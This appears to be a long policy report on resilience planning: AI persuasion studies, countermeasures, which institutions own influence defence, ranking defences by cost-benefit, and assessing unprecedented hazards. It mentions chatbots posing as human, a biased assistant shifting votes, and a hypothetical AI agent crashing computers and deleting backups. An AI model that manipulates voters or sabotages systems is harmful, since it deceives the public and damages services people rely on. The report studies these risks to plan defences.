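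In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask UK adults to sign real petitions. Across two experiments with a total of 14,779 people, conversations averaging seven minutes raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that won most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Monitoring that only tracked opinion polls could therefore miss this kind of influence entirely.

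### Why the effect on elections has been small

Changing someone's vote is harder than changing their view on a policy they have barely considered. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and American participants' views shifted by a couple of points on a 100-point scale, according to Scientific American. The shifts were larger in Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to real campaigns (Nature Asia, 2025).

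Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests small effects so far. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies investigating influence operations found little evidence that people widely shared the operations' content. They also report that only about 1% of the material flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. That figure may be too low because AI-written text is hard to recognise, but the true share would have to be many times higher to change this conclusion.

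The main obstacle to persuading voters with chatbots is getting their attention. Researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot, and campaigns can't easily do this with millions of voters. In their 2025 study, Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. They still thought the risk was limited for now because traditional methods were much easier to scale.

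This reassurance would no longer apply if the persuasion came from an assistant that people already use. To illustrate with invented figures, if a campaign in an election with five million voters gets 1% of them to talk to its chatbot and changes the votes of 4% of those, it changes 2,000 votes. If 40% of voters ask a popular assistant about politics, and a slight bias in its answers changes the votes of 0.5% of those, the bias changes 10,000 votes, although the persuasion is eight times weaker. A small bias in a popular product may therefore deserve more attention than a very persuasive campaign tool.

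The bias wouldn't have to be deliberate. Vargiu and Nai point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that models instructed to be truthful can still spread inaccuracies unevenly between the two sides.

### Do the countermeasures work?

The evidence for media literacy is moderately encouraging, but most of it predates convincing AI forgeries. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) gave Americans a short list of tips for spotting false news. The tips increased the gap between people's accuracy ratings for real and false headlines by 26.5%. The gap grew by 17.5% in a highly educated online sample in India, but didn't grow in a largely rural one. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence that education or AI literacy protects people against manipulation by AI, and people who know a lot about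 AI seem just as easy to deceive as anyone else.

Labels do little to reduce persuasion. In one of the 2025 experiments, some chatbots introduced themselves as AI and others pretended to be human. Their immediate effects differed by 0.00 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.033, compared with an overall chatbot effect of 0.363 points. So the label could have weakened the persuasion by at most about a fifth. This isn't very surprising, because an accurate argument is just as good when it comes from a machine. Labels may still be useful for forged videos, where viewers mainly want to know whether the event happened.

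Detection tools for forged images and video perform about 50% worse on real-world fakes than on the standard tests, according to Bengio and colleagues. When forgeries are rare, most of even a good tool's warnings can be wrong. Suppose 1,000 of a million videos are forged, and a tool catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the genuine ones. It will flag 900 forgeries and 9,990 genuine videos, so only about 8% of its warnings will be right. During an emergency, that is accurate enough for deciding which videos staff should check first, but not for removing videos automatically.

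The most impressive countermeasure is AI persuasion itself. Bengio and colleagues summarise an experiment with 2,190 people in which a three-turn conversation with a chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later. But this works only on people willing to have the conversation, and a government that deployed such a chatbot would be trying to change its citizens' beliefs.

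### Sweden has an owner and the United States closed several

Sweden has made one institution, the Psychological Defence Agency, responsible for dealing with foreign influence campaigns. It opened in January 2022, reviving work that an earlier board did from 1954 to 2008. It identifies and analyses misleading information that foreign actors direct at Sweden, helps other authorities respond, and trains officials and journalists. It has a duty and a budget but can't order anyone to take down a post, so it depends on others to act. The agency is evidence that a democracy can assign this work, but not that the work reduces harm, which would be very hard to measure.

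The United States moved in the opposite direction. In February 2025 the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the cybersecurity agency CISA halted its work on election misinformation. In April the State Department closed the successor to its Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda. In August the Director of National Intelligence announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Intelligence agencies still watch foreign governments, but the closures left no obvious civilian office with a duty to warn the public or local election officials about an influence campaign aimed at them.

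Under the ownership test, most of the remaining work is left to firms. Social media companies can find coordinated accounts and AI companies can correct their chatbots, but no American institution is required to check that they do. State election officials do own the official voting rules and could test the chatbots against them.

### The case against a state owner

The administration justified the American closures as a defence of free speech. Officials and Republican members of Congress argued that such offices had pressed platforms to suppress lawful posts by Americans. The Supreme Court considered similar complaints in *Murthy v. Missouri* in 2024 but ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, so it did not decide whether the government had broken the law.

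The objection holds whatever those offices did, because any government that has to identify falsehoods will be tempted to include criticism of itself, and even honest officials make mistakes. For several months in 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that Covid-19 was man-made, then stopped when the question began to look more open. If a state agency had written that rule, people would have had far fewer ways around it. The OECD accepts much of this argument. It acknowledges in its recommendation that "disinformation" is difficult to define, that laws against legal but harmful content can restrict free expression, and that governments sometimes spread disinformation themselves.

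Supporters reply that leaving this work undone isn't neutral, because foreign governments keep running covert campaigns and a few companies decide privately what to remove.

Governments have tried to meet the objection in several ways. Sweden's agency deals only with foreign influence, not domestic debate. This boundary is sensible, but real campaigns cross it. From late 2021, accounts abroad spread the false claim that Swedish social services were kidnapping Muslim children, while some of the protesters were parents in Sweden with grievances about custody decisions. An agency could expose the foreign accounts without disputing the parents' right to complain, but it would have to be very careful to keep the two separate. France's equivalent, Viginum, has an outside ethics and scientific committee that oversees its work.

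Another option is to publish every contact between officials and platforms, so that courts and journalists can see any pressure. The OECD calls for clear guidelines and more transparency about these contacts. Governments can also leave the measuring to outsiders, as happened with the chatbot tests. However, those testers depend on donations and could stop at any time. A public fund with an independent board could pay for the tests without choosing the questions.

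The safest design gives the state only the tasks that require no judgement about other people's speech. It can authenticate its own messages, publish voting rules in every major language, and use drills to measure how quickly it issues corrections. These tasks address much of the danger from forged emergency messages and wrong answers about voting. They do far less about organised persuasion, where putting the state in charge would be most useful but also most open to abuse. For that hazard, a government could require platforms to report how quickly they find planted networks, and keep its own officials out of decisions about which posts to remove.

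## Deciding which gaps to close first

A planner who has measured gaps in hospital recovery, disease detection and public warnings still has to decide which to spend money on first. The largest gap isn't necessarily the best choice, because a gap's size depends on a target that somebody chose and doesn't reflect how much harm the gap could lead to, what closing it would cost, or whether someone else is about to close it. If a state can't restore any of its public libraries' computers within three days, the libraries have a gap of 100%, but few people would fix them before the hospitals in the invented ransomware example, which have a gap of 65%.

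Planners can instead sort hazards by likelihood and severity, score each project on several criteria, or estimate how much loss each project would prevent relative to its cost. These methods often produce different rankings, and sorting by likelihood and severity can even get the order backwards.

### When a risk matrix gets the order wrong

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Its cells are usually green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high. Assessors put each hazard in a cell and deal with those in red cells first. The World Health Organization uses this method for disease outbreaks, and the British government uses it in its National Risk Register.

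Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless" when more severe hazards are rarer. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain his example, which measures risk as frequency times severity and assumes that frequency equals a constant minus severity.

Suppose the constant is 0.75, and anything above 0.5 on either scale counts as high. A hazard that is high on one scale and low on the other goes in a medium cell, and one that is low on both goes in the low cell.

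| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Cell | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 (low) | 0.65 (high) | Medium | 0.065 |
| B | 0.35 (low) | 0.40 (low) | Low | 0.140 |

The assessor would deal with A first, although B carries more than twice the risk. Under these assumptions, every medium hazard has a risk below 0.125 and every low hazard has a risk of at least 0.125, so the matrix gets every comparison between the two groups wrong, while choosing at random would get about half of them right.

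Among real hazards, the more severe ones tend to be rarer, though the relationship is not this exact. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this tendency in many, if not most, uses of risk matrices, partly because people have already worked to make the worst events rare.

Cox also worked out how to colour a matrix to avoid the crudest errors, as the Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. Every red hazard should carry more risk than every green one. A small rise in likelihood and severity shouldn't move a hazard straight from green to red. Equal risks should get the same colour, at least at the extremes. Only one three-colour, 3×3 matrix meets these conditions. Its lowest-likelihood row and lowest-severity column are green, the opposite corner is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

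If the likelihood axis is divided into three equal parts, any hazard with a yearly probability below one in three is therefore green, however severe. That would include almost every catastrophe a planner might worry about. Many organisations don't follow these rules, though. An article in the Journal of Petroleum Technology found that most of the papers it examined coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

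### What defenders of matrices reply

The usual defence of matrices is that they are quick and easy to follow. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* says they give managers a fast overview of the most significant issues, so that attention goes where it will do most good. The European Food Safety Authority's guidance, described in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, adds that a matrix gives an assessment structure and lets other people see what the assessor did. But it also cites research in which people using matrices rated risks very differently from one another. A matrix lets others see these disagreements but doesn't resolve them.

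Vatanpour and colleagues provide a better defence, because they tested Cox's warning on real data. They placed 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions in Canada on a matrix. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81 between frequency and severity, the condition Cox had warned about. The matrix still ordered its categories correctly, since every infection in the medium category carried more risk than every infection in the low one. Errors appeared only when the researchers added four hypothetical infections.

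This result is only partly reassuring. The severity scores were the researchers' own judgements, and none of the 12 infections reached the two highest risk categories. Risks within the low category differed by a factor of about 1,000, so the matrix was no use for choosing among them. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that matrices are useful for starting a discussion but shouldn't determine the decision.

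Their matrix may have done well partly because each frequency category covered values about ten times as large as those in the category below. Scales like this suit hazards that range from common nuisances to rare disasters, but people often misread them. In the UK's register, each likelihood category covers a range five times higher than the last, so moving a hazard down from the top category lowers its likelihood by far more percentage points than moving it down from the second-lowest, even though both moves look like one step.

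*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested this kind of matrix in two experiments with 2,699 people. A matrix wasn't always better than a short paragraph of text. Labelling the steps 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 helped people understand the matrix.

Some critics would replace risk matrices with fully quantitative methods, including Krisper (2021), who lists 24 problems in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*. Others would keep matrices but repair them. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes building multi-level warnings from probabilistic forecasts of severity and then checking how well the warnings performed.

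Even with better colours and labels, a matrix wouldn't be suitable for dividing a budget, because it leaves out what a defence costs and how much good it would do. A hazard can be rated red even if nobody knows how to reduce it, and a cheap fix for a yellow hazard might be the best use of the money.

### Adding up points

An assessor can include the missing information by scoring each project, for example with up to five points for the severity of the hazard, its urgency, how much others neglect it, and how well the project would work. Simple scores like this can outperform intuition if someone has checked their predictions against reality, according to Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), but organisations often use them without checking them. Checking will be especially hard for AI-related catastrophes because there are few past cases.

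Adding points can also rank an ineffective project too high. A project that addresses a severe, urgent and neglected hazard but doesn't work at all would get 15 points out of 20, so it could beat a project that scores three on everything. Multiplying the scores, as the INFORM index does with its three dimensions, would give the ineffective project zero.

The choice of which gaps to close first should also depend on cost. In *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, Cox (2012) simulated ways of choosing which risks to reduce with a fixed budget. Ranking by simple measures of risk sometimes achieved only 60% of the largest possible risk reduction. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100%, except with the smallest budgets. Real planners probably won't do as well, because they have to estimate costs and benefits, and because the simulation assumed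 that projects didn't affect one another.

### A formula for comparing gaps

A planner can put these considerations into one formula:

Score = yearly probability × loss × share of loss averted × chance that nobody else closes the gap ÷ yearly cost

The probability and loss describe the hazard. The share averted is the fraction of that loss the project would prevent, and the fourth term lowers the score if someone else might do the work anyway. A score of 1.5 means each dollar spent is expected to avert $1.50 of loss.

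The figures below are invented, with losses and costs in billions of dollars.

| Gap | Yearly probability | Loss | Share averted | Chance nobody else closes it | Yearly cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital recovery | 0.2 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | **1.5** |
| Pathogen detection | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 | **1.4** |
| Authenticated official messages | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.05 | **1.08** |

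Hospital recovery comes first, although hospital attacks aren't the largest hazard. Multiplying probability by loss gives an expected yearly loss of $10 billion for the pathogen, $2 billion for the hospital attacks and $0.3 billion for the forged messages. Cox's consistent 3×3 matrix wouldn't help rank them, because all three have a yearly probability below one in three and would be green.

Ranking projects by benefit per dollar works less well when a budget covers only a few of them, so the planner should then compare whole packages. Suppose the planner has exactly $1 billion a year and can't build part of a detection network. If they start at the top of the list, they fund hospital recovery and can no longer afford detection. They can still fund authenticated messages, and the two projects together avert about $0.35 billion a year. Spending the whole budget on detection would avert $1.4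 billion.

The chance that nobody else will act is often the easiest estimate to improve. The score for hospital recovery falls to zero if the hospitals say they have already arranged the money, and doubles to 3 if they say nobody plans to pay for it. A phone call could therefore improve the ranking more than another month of modelling. Funders should also tell one another what they intend to do, because two of them could each lower the score for the same gap, thinking the other will probably close it.

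### How one uncertain number changes the order

The probability of a severe engineered pandemic is much harder to establish, and the ranking depends heavily on it:

| Yearly probability of the pathogen | Score for detection | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.14 | Last |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | Second |
| 0.03 | 4.2 | First |

Detection ranks above authenticated messages if the event's probability is more than about 0.8%, and above hospital recovery if it is more than about 1.1%. The example uses an estimate of 1%, but nobody can tell 1% from 1.1% for an event like this, so a planner should treat hospital recovery and detection as tied for first.

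The calculation is still useful because it shows which disagreements matter. Two experts who put the probability at 2% and 3% would both rank detection first, so they needn't resolve their dispute before the planner acts. Experts who say 0.1% and 3% disagree about whether detection is worth its cost at all. Hospital recovery has a score of 1.5 in either case, so the planner can start on it while they argue. (There are also methods of choosing defences that don't require a probability.)

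Planners should test the other terms in the same way. If a drill shows that the hospital project would avert 25% of the loss rather than 30%, its score falls to 1.25 and detection ranks above it.

### Corrections for a real ranking

The simple formula scores each project as if its effect didn't depend on the others. In the example, detection averts 20% of the loss only if someone can act on the alert. Without masks or tests to distribute, it might avert 2%, which would cut its score to 0.14. Masks and tests without early detection might avert 10% for another $1 billion a year, for a score of 0.7. Neither looks worth buying on its own, but if the two together would avert 50%, the package would score 1.75 and beat hospital recovery.

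When one weak part of a defence can cancel the benefit of the rest, planners should score the defence as a whole. They should also recalculate the score with each part removed in turn, because otherwise someone could hide a useless project inside a good package.

Some measures help against several hazards, so planners should add up all the benefits before dividing by the cost. Suppose the hospital project would also help after a faulty software update, which has a yearly probability of 0.5 and would cost $1 billion. If the project averts the same share of the loss and the chance that nobody else acts is the same, its score rises from 1.5 to about 1.9, and the extra benefit doesn't depend on any forecast about AI.

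The case for general defences is particularly strong in biology, where an attacker could choose among many pathogens. *The four pillars* argues for defences that would work even against pathogens nobody has thought of, such as protective equipment and early warning. RAND considered different defences for three airborne threats: respirators and air decontamination for a pathogen that spreads fast, early detection for one that spreads widely before symptoms appear, and safe zones and protective equipment for one that persists in the environment. Protective equipment, including respirators, is useful in two of these scenarios, so a planner who scored it against only one would undervalue it.

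Returns usually diminish as spending grows. The hospital project's score of 1.5 is an average. The first $100 million might avert $200 million in losses and the second only $100 million, so the two halves would score 2 and 1. The best order would then be the first half of the hospital project, detection, authenticated messages, and the rest of the hospital project. A planner could find such differences fairly easily by asking each agency what it would do with half the money.

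Lead times matter because a defence does little good until it is ready. Over ten years, a detection network that takes four years to build provides six years of protection. If it costs $1 billion every year, including during construction, its score falls from 1.4 to 0.84. A score that is low for this reason can still be an argument for starting sooner. If the yearly probability is likely to reach 3% by the time the network is ready, its ten-year score is about 2.5, and waiting until the danger is obvious would leave society without the network in the years when it is most valuable.

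Planners also have to subtract any help a defence gives to attackers. Suppose the state publishes a tool that finds flaws in hospital software. The tool would avert 30% of the loss from an attack, but criminals can use it too, which raises the yearly probability of an attack from 20% to 25%. The expected yearly loss falls from $2 billion to $1.75 billion, but it would fall to $1.4 billion if criminals couldn't use the tool. If the probability rose above about 29%, the tool would increase the expected loss. Restricting it to verified defenders might preserve most of the benefit, though it would also exclude some small hospitals that can't pass the checks.

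Attackers can also change targets. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, warn against treating terrorists like failing machine parts, because terrorists look for information and compare options before they act. Criminals may do the same. Hospitals that recover quickly have less reason to pay a ransom, so criminals may move on to water utilities. The hospitals would be safer, but the score would overstate the benefit to the country.

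### Who should choose the weights

Even with perfect forecasts, a planner would still have to decide how many dollars of damage are as bad as one death. Suppose the hospital attack would kill 500 people and faster recovery would reduce deaths by the same proportion as other losses. Counting each death as $10 million of damage raises the project's score from 1.5 to 2.25, while counting it as $2 million raises the score only to 1.65.

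Leaving deaths out amounts to valuing them at zero. It would be better to use the same value for every person and publish the expected number of deaths separately, so that readers can apply their own value. Basing the value on earnings would push defences for poor areas down the list. Counting financial losses already does this to some extent, since shutting down a bank costs far more than shutting down a rural clinic.

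The formula treats a 1% chance of losing $1,000 billion as equal to a certain loss of $10 billion. Many people would consider the first worse, because a society may be unable to recover from such a large loss. A planner can account for this by raising losses to a power slightly above one. With a power of 1.1 and the hospital attack as the baseline, the score for pathogen detection rises from 1.4 to about 2.2, which easily puts it in first place.

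Caution can also favour the hospitals. There is about a 90% chance that the pathogen won't appear within ten years, in which case the detection network will have averted nothing. The chance that the hospital attack won't happen in that time is only about 11%, so a funder who dislikes spending money for no result will prefer the hospitals. Funders should say whether by risk aversion they mean avoiding the worst outcomes or avoiding spending that makes no difference. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* compares how different forms of risk aversion change the ranking of charitable causes.

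Giving extra weight to enormous losses also lets anyone push a project up the list by imagining a bigger disaster. A one-in-100,000 chance of losing a million billion dollars has the same expected loss as the pathogen in the example, though there may be almost no evidence for it. One solution is for elected officials to set aside part of the budget for catastrophes and have planners rank projects within that part. The officials then decide openly how much to spend on speculative dangers, and one extreme estimate can't divert money from every ordinary defence.

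Experts and the public may disagree about priorities, as the US Environmental Protection Agency found when its staff compared the risks it dealt with. Hammitt writes in *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis* that the agency's spending mostly followed public perceptions rather than the risks its staff considered largest. The public may have been misinformed, or it may have cared about things the staff hadn't counted, such as whether people exposed to a danger had any choice about it.

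A sensible approach is for specialists to estimate probabilities, costs and effects, and for elected officials to set the weights after consulting the public. The officials should publish the weights before anyone calculates the scores, because otherwise it is easy to adjust the weights until a favoured project wins. The planner can then try several reasonable sets of weights. A project that stays near the top under all of them is a safer choice than one that comes first under only one.

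### What governments and funders have chosen

In 2025 and 2026, governments and funders chose AI resilience projects mainly by setting priority areas and inviting proposals, with little sign of explicit calculation.

The UK AI Security Institute chose its priorities by severity and feasibility. The 2026 US homeland security grants set minimum shares that reflect political priorities. Elected governments are entitled to set such shares, but the shares don't depend on how much a project would achieve.

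American spending on biological defences has also tended to follow a list of known threats. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* criticises PHEMCE, the federal body that coordinates medical countermeasures, for spending most of its budget on drugs and vaccines that each target a single pathogen. Air filters and better respirators would work against many airborne pathogens, but PHEMCE's process is poorly suited to funding them. Planners can avoid this kind of mistake by adding up a measure's benefits across hazards.

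Private funders have been more explicit about their priorities. In its *Request for Proposals* on biosecurity, which closed in May 2026, the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving said it expected to direct more than $100 million to the field that year. Its core areas were reducing transmission with masks and clean air, safeguards on dangerous technologies, policy and advocacy, and training people to work in the field. It particularly encouraged applicants who would judge themselves by a concrete real-world result.

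Coefficient Giving said it was much less likely to fund detection by genetic sequencing, even though national detection of unfamiliar pathogens is one of the clearest unowned gaps in the United States. This could still be a reasonable choice, because a national network needs steady public money and the funder listed advocacy for such money among the projects it might support. Under the formula, a small grant that persuades a government to build the network could score far higher than one that builds a tiny part of it. But this depends on the advocacy succeeding, and campaigns are hard to evaluate.

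In AI governance, Coefficient Giving closed its call for proposals in January 2026 and moved more staff time into looking for critical gaps itself. This should help with gaps that no institution owns, because an institution is unlikely to apply for a grant to solve a problem it doesn't consider its responsibility.

By mid-2026, the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience. *Resilience in the age of AI*, by its head of AI resilience, Wojciech Zaremba, named biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people as the initial areas. He said they combined large, near-term risks with the chance of an immediate impact. In biology, the foundation will favour measures that work against many pathogens. In cybersecurity, it expects to put significant resources into important organisations that can't afford to defend themselves.

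These criteria cover most of the formula, including probability, loss and effectiveness. The preference for poorly funded defenders is also partly a judgement about who else will pay. But the essay gives no estimates for any of these, so outsiders can't tell why the list includes young people but not, say, forged emergency messages. The emphasis on near-term risks and immediate impact could also disadvantage defences that take years to build.

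The foundation addressed the last term of the formula's numerator more directly in its health research programme. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants, partly because no single institution may have enough incentive or capacity to pay for some valuable datasets. Funders of AI defences could likewise ask whether any single institution has enough incentive and capacity to pay for a given defence.

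The largest commitment came in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access to the company's cybersecurity tools, with training and technical support. OpenAI aimed for recipients to use the access within six months. It said it was "starting where the gap is greatest", and gave priority to operators of essential services such as water and electricity, along with local governments, smaller banks and non-profits. It reserved its specialised models for approved organisations, which is one way to limit how much defensive tools help attackers.

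The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reports that the $1 billion consists of credits, access and training, which makes it hard to compare with a cash grant of that size. It also reports that OpenAI announced the programme the day it released GPT-6 Astra, a model the company classifies as Critical for cyber capability. There is a good argument that a company adding to a hazard should help pay for the defences. But OpenAI also gains customers if utilities come to rely on its tools, so it shouldn't be the only judge of where those tools would do most good.

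A utility with 12 employees may also find more flaws than its staff can fix, and it could lose the tools when the subsidy ends. OpenAI acknowledges that access is useful only with training and support, and it has started a pilot with an organisation that already helps local governments and water systems with cybersecurity. How much credit utilities use will be a poor measure of whether the programme worked. A better measure would be how many had repaired their serious flaws after six months, and how many could still do so a year later.

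## Assessing hazards that have no historical record

The priority formula starts with a yearly probability, which can't be looked up for a disaster that has never happened. Planners call this deep uncertainty, meaning that experts don't know the probabilities, or can't agree on them or on the model for calculating them. Governments have made mistakes here by leaving unprecedented hazards off their lists, treating attackers as if they were natural events, and preparing carefully for a different disaster from the one that occurred.

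### Hazards with no frequency

Even floods can be hard to assess from historical records. Records of a river's flow may cover only 50 to 100 years, which is far too short for estimating a flood that comes once in a thousand years. Hydrologists extend the record by studying traces that ancient floods left in the landscape. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), written for the US Congress, judged the department's flood, earthquake and hurricane models to be near the state of the art. But it noted that estimates from mature methods are often uncertain by a factor of three to ten.

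Geology also helps to estimate the chance of a supereruption. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report for the same department, puts it at about 1 in 15,000 a year. The report could give no such figure for AI. It describes the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe as "deeply uncertain", with little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling to assess it. Probability can be uncertain even for a hazard whose direct effects are well known, such as nuclear war, where estimates of the chance of it happening this century run from negligible to more than 80%.

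A list limited to reasonably likely hazards, like the THIRA's, can easily omit AI hazards, because it excludes those with no evidence either way along with those judged unlikely. It would be better to ask whether there is a plausible way for the event to happen and how much harm it would do.

Planners can estimate the cost of an AI incident by analogy. Jackson describes earlier work with David Frelinger that used cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters as models for AI incidents costing from millions to billions of dollars. The planner picks a real event that did damage in a similar way, finds out what it cost, lists what would be different if AI had caused it, and adjusts the cost for each difference separately so that others can challenge each adjustment.

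The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 is a good starting point. It cost about $13 billion worldwide, partly because technicians had to repair the affected computers by hand. In a hypothetical attack, an AI agent crashes the same computers through the same update system and also deletes the backups for a tenth of them, which makes those ten times as expensive to restore. The other nine-tenths would still cost $11.7 billion and the tenth without backups would cost $13 billion, for a total of about $25 billion.

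The probability of an incident is still unknown. RAND describes Jackson and Frelinger's report as a way to consider what must be true for the benefits of prevention and response to justify their costs. In the example, a defence that costs $200 million a year and averts 40% of the $25 billion loss would save $10 billion per incident, so it breaks even if the yearly probability of an incident is 2%. Officials then only have to decide whether the probability is above or below 2%.

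Analogy works best for moderate incidents like these. Assessors have no past event to adjust when the hazard is an AI system that takes over computers in many countries at once.

### Asking experts in a structured way

Without a usable analogy, planners usually turn to experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. This stops the most senior expert from setting the answer. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 24 American experts expressed limited optimism about 11 categories of measures. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the same method with 272 experts to ask which risks are most severe and who should deal with them.

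A Delphi study can show how far experts agree, but they may agree on something false. The statistician Roger Cooke developed a method that first tests experts on questions from their own field to which the organiser already knows the answers. The experts give a range for each answer, and the organiser gives more weight to those whose ranges prove accurate and narrow. Studies usually find that many experts set their ranges too narrow, and that weighting by test results generally beats a plain average.

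Forecasters' record on AI is short and not very encouraging. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with a history of accurate forecasts gave AI roughly a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it about 9%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This suggests treating the forecasters' low probabilities for AI events with caution, although one surprise doesn't prove that they were badly calibrated.

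The problem gets worse when a model needs hundreds of such judgements. The National Research Council said that the Department of Homeland Security's model of biological terrorism required many more expert estimates than the limited knowledge of the subject could support. Reviewers had already told the department in 2008 not to base decisions on the model until its deficiencies were fixed. A planner would do better to ask experts a few questions that could change a decision, such as whether the probability in the CrowdStrike example exceeds 2%.

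### Attackers choose their targets

Neglecting a levee doesn't make heavy rain more likely, but neglecting a water utility's computers may well attract an attack. Homeland-security analysts have often calculated risk as

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability the chance that it succeeds, and consequence the damage if it does. The National Research Council thought this a sensible way to organise information but an inadequate way to calculate the risk of terrorism, because the terms aren't independent. Reducing one target's vulnerability can increase the threat to another.

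Brown and Cox made a similar criticism, and an invented example shows how much it can matter. Analysts expect one large attack next year and estimate an 80% chance that it hits hospitals and a 20% chance that it hits water utilities. The government can spend its whole budget on hospitals or split it between the two. Losses are in billions of dollars.

| Plan | Loss if hospitals are hit | Loss if water is hit | Expected loss at 80:20 | Loss if attackers pick the worse target |
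|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8 | 9.6 | 10 |
| Protect hospitals only | 4 | 8 | **4.8** | 8 |
| Protect both | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | **6** |

With fixed probabilities, protecting only the hospitals looks best. But if the attackers notice and switch to water, the government would have done better to protect both.

The last column assumes that attackers want to do as much damage as possible and know where the defences are. Criminals mostly want money, and they may not know which hospitals have good backups. Real attackers probably fall somewhere between these two descriptions. In this example, protecting only the hospitals is better if fewer than half of attackers would target water, so analysts can concentrate on whether that is the case.

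The National Research Council recommended several alternatives to fixed probabilities. Analysts can use game theory and attacker-defender models to work out the attacker's best move against each possible defence, as the last column does crudely. They can use Bayesian methods to update the probability of an attack as evidence about attackers' activity arrives. They can also hire a red team, a group of experts who try to get past the defences, which is especially useful when there is no record because the team can discover methods that nobody had thought to put in the model.

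FEMA halved the weight of threat in its formula for some grants, from 0.20 to 0.10, because it was worried about attacks unlike any seen before. The results then depended less on guesses about terrorists. But they already depended mostly on population counts, and a big city isn't necessarily badly defended.

The review is 16 years old, so it is weak evidence about the department's current models. But the mathematical objection still holds, and AI may make it more important. If an AI agent can adapt an attack on hospital software to water-utility software in an afternoon, attackers will be able to switch targets much faster than a government can reallocate its budget.

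### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

In 2019 many people thought the UK was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's risk assessments included only two scenarios for human infectious diseases. In the 2019 edition, the scenario for pandemic influenza had 820,000 deaths and the scenario for any other new infection had 200. By June 2023, official figures showed more than 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19, over a thousand times as many as in the second scenario.

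The two scenarios left an important gap in planning because neither required testing and tracing that could grow to the size of a pandemic. The UK had no such system when it needed one. Planners assumed that basic contact tracing would stop the small outbreak, so they didn't have to ask whether it could work for millions of people. For influenza, they assumed mass illness and planned to cope with it instead of stopping the spread.

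Successive risk assessments also stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread to several countries in 2002–03. The Inquiry asked for the plan, received nothing that fitted the description, and was not satisfied that one had ever existed. Assessors should therefore ask to see any plan that is cited as evidence of capability.

Hallett found that SARS and the related disease MERS had made another coronavirus outbreak foreseeable, even one on a pandemic scale. She therefore rejected some witnesses' description of Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event so far beyond experience that nobody could have foreseen it. A 2010 review of the response to swine flu had already expressed concern that people might mistake a worst-case scenario for a prediction. Hallett also accepted that it would have been unreasonable to expect the UK to be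 fully prepared for an unknown pathogen on this scale.

The officials' best defence was their limited capacity. Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat that produced the risk assessments, told the Inquiry that the secretariat couldn't realistically plan for multiple pandemic scenarios, and that the system worked by identifying capabilities and adapting them quickly. Hallett nonetheless recommends assessing a wider range of scenarios, and agrees with the Royal Academy of Engineering that likelihood should count for less because it is so hard to judge.

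The National Research Council warned that long lists of speculative attacks can disrupt planning. Planners can keep the number down by choosing scenarios that require different capabilities. For a pandemic, they might use a respiratory virus that spreads before people have symptoms, a disease that spreads by touch and kills a third of the people who catch it, and one that spreads through drinking water. They would learn much less from adding a second respiratory virus that causes twice as many deaths.

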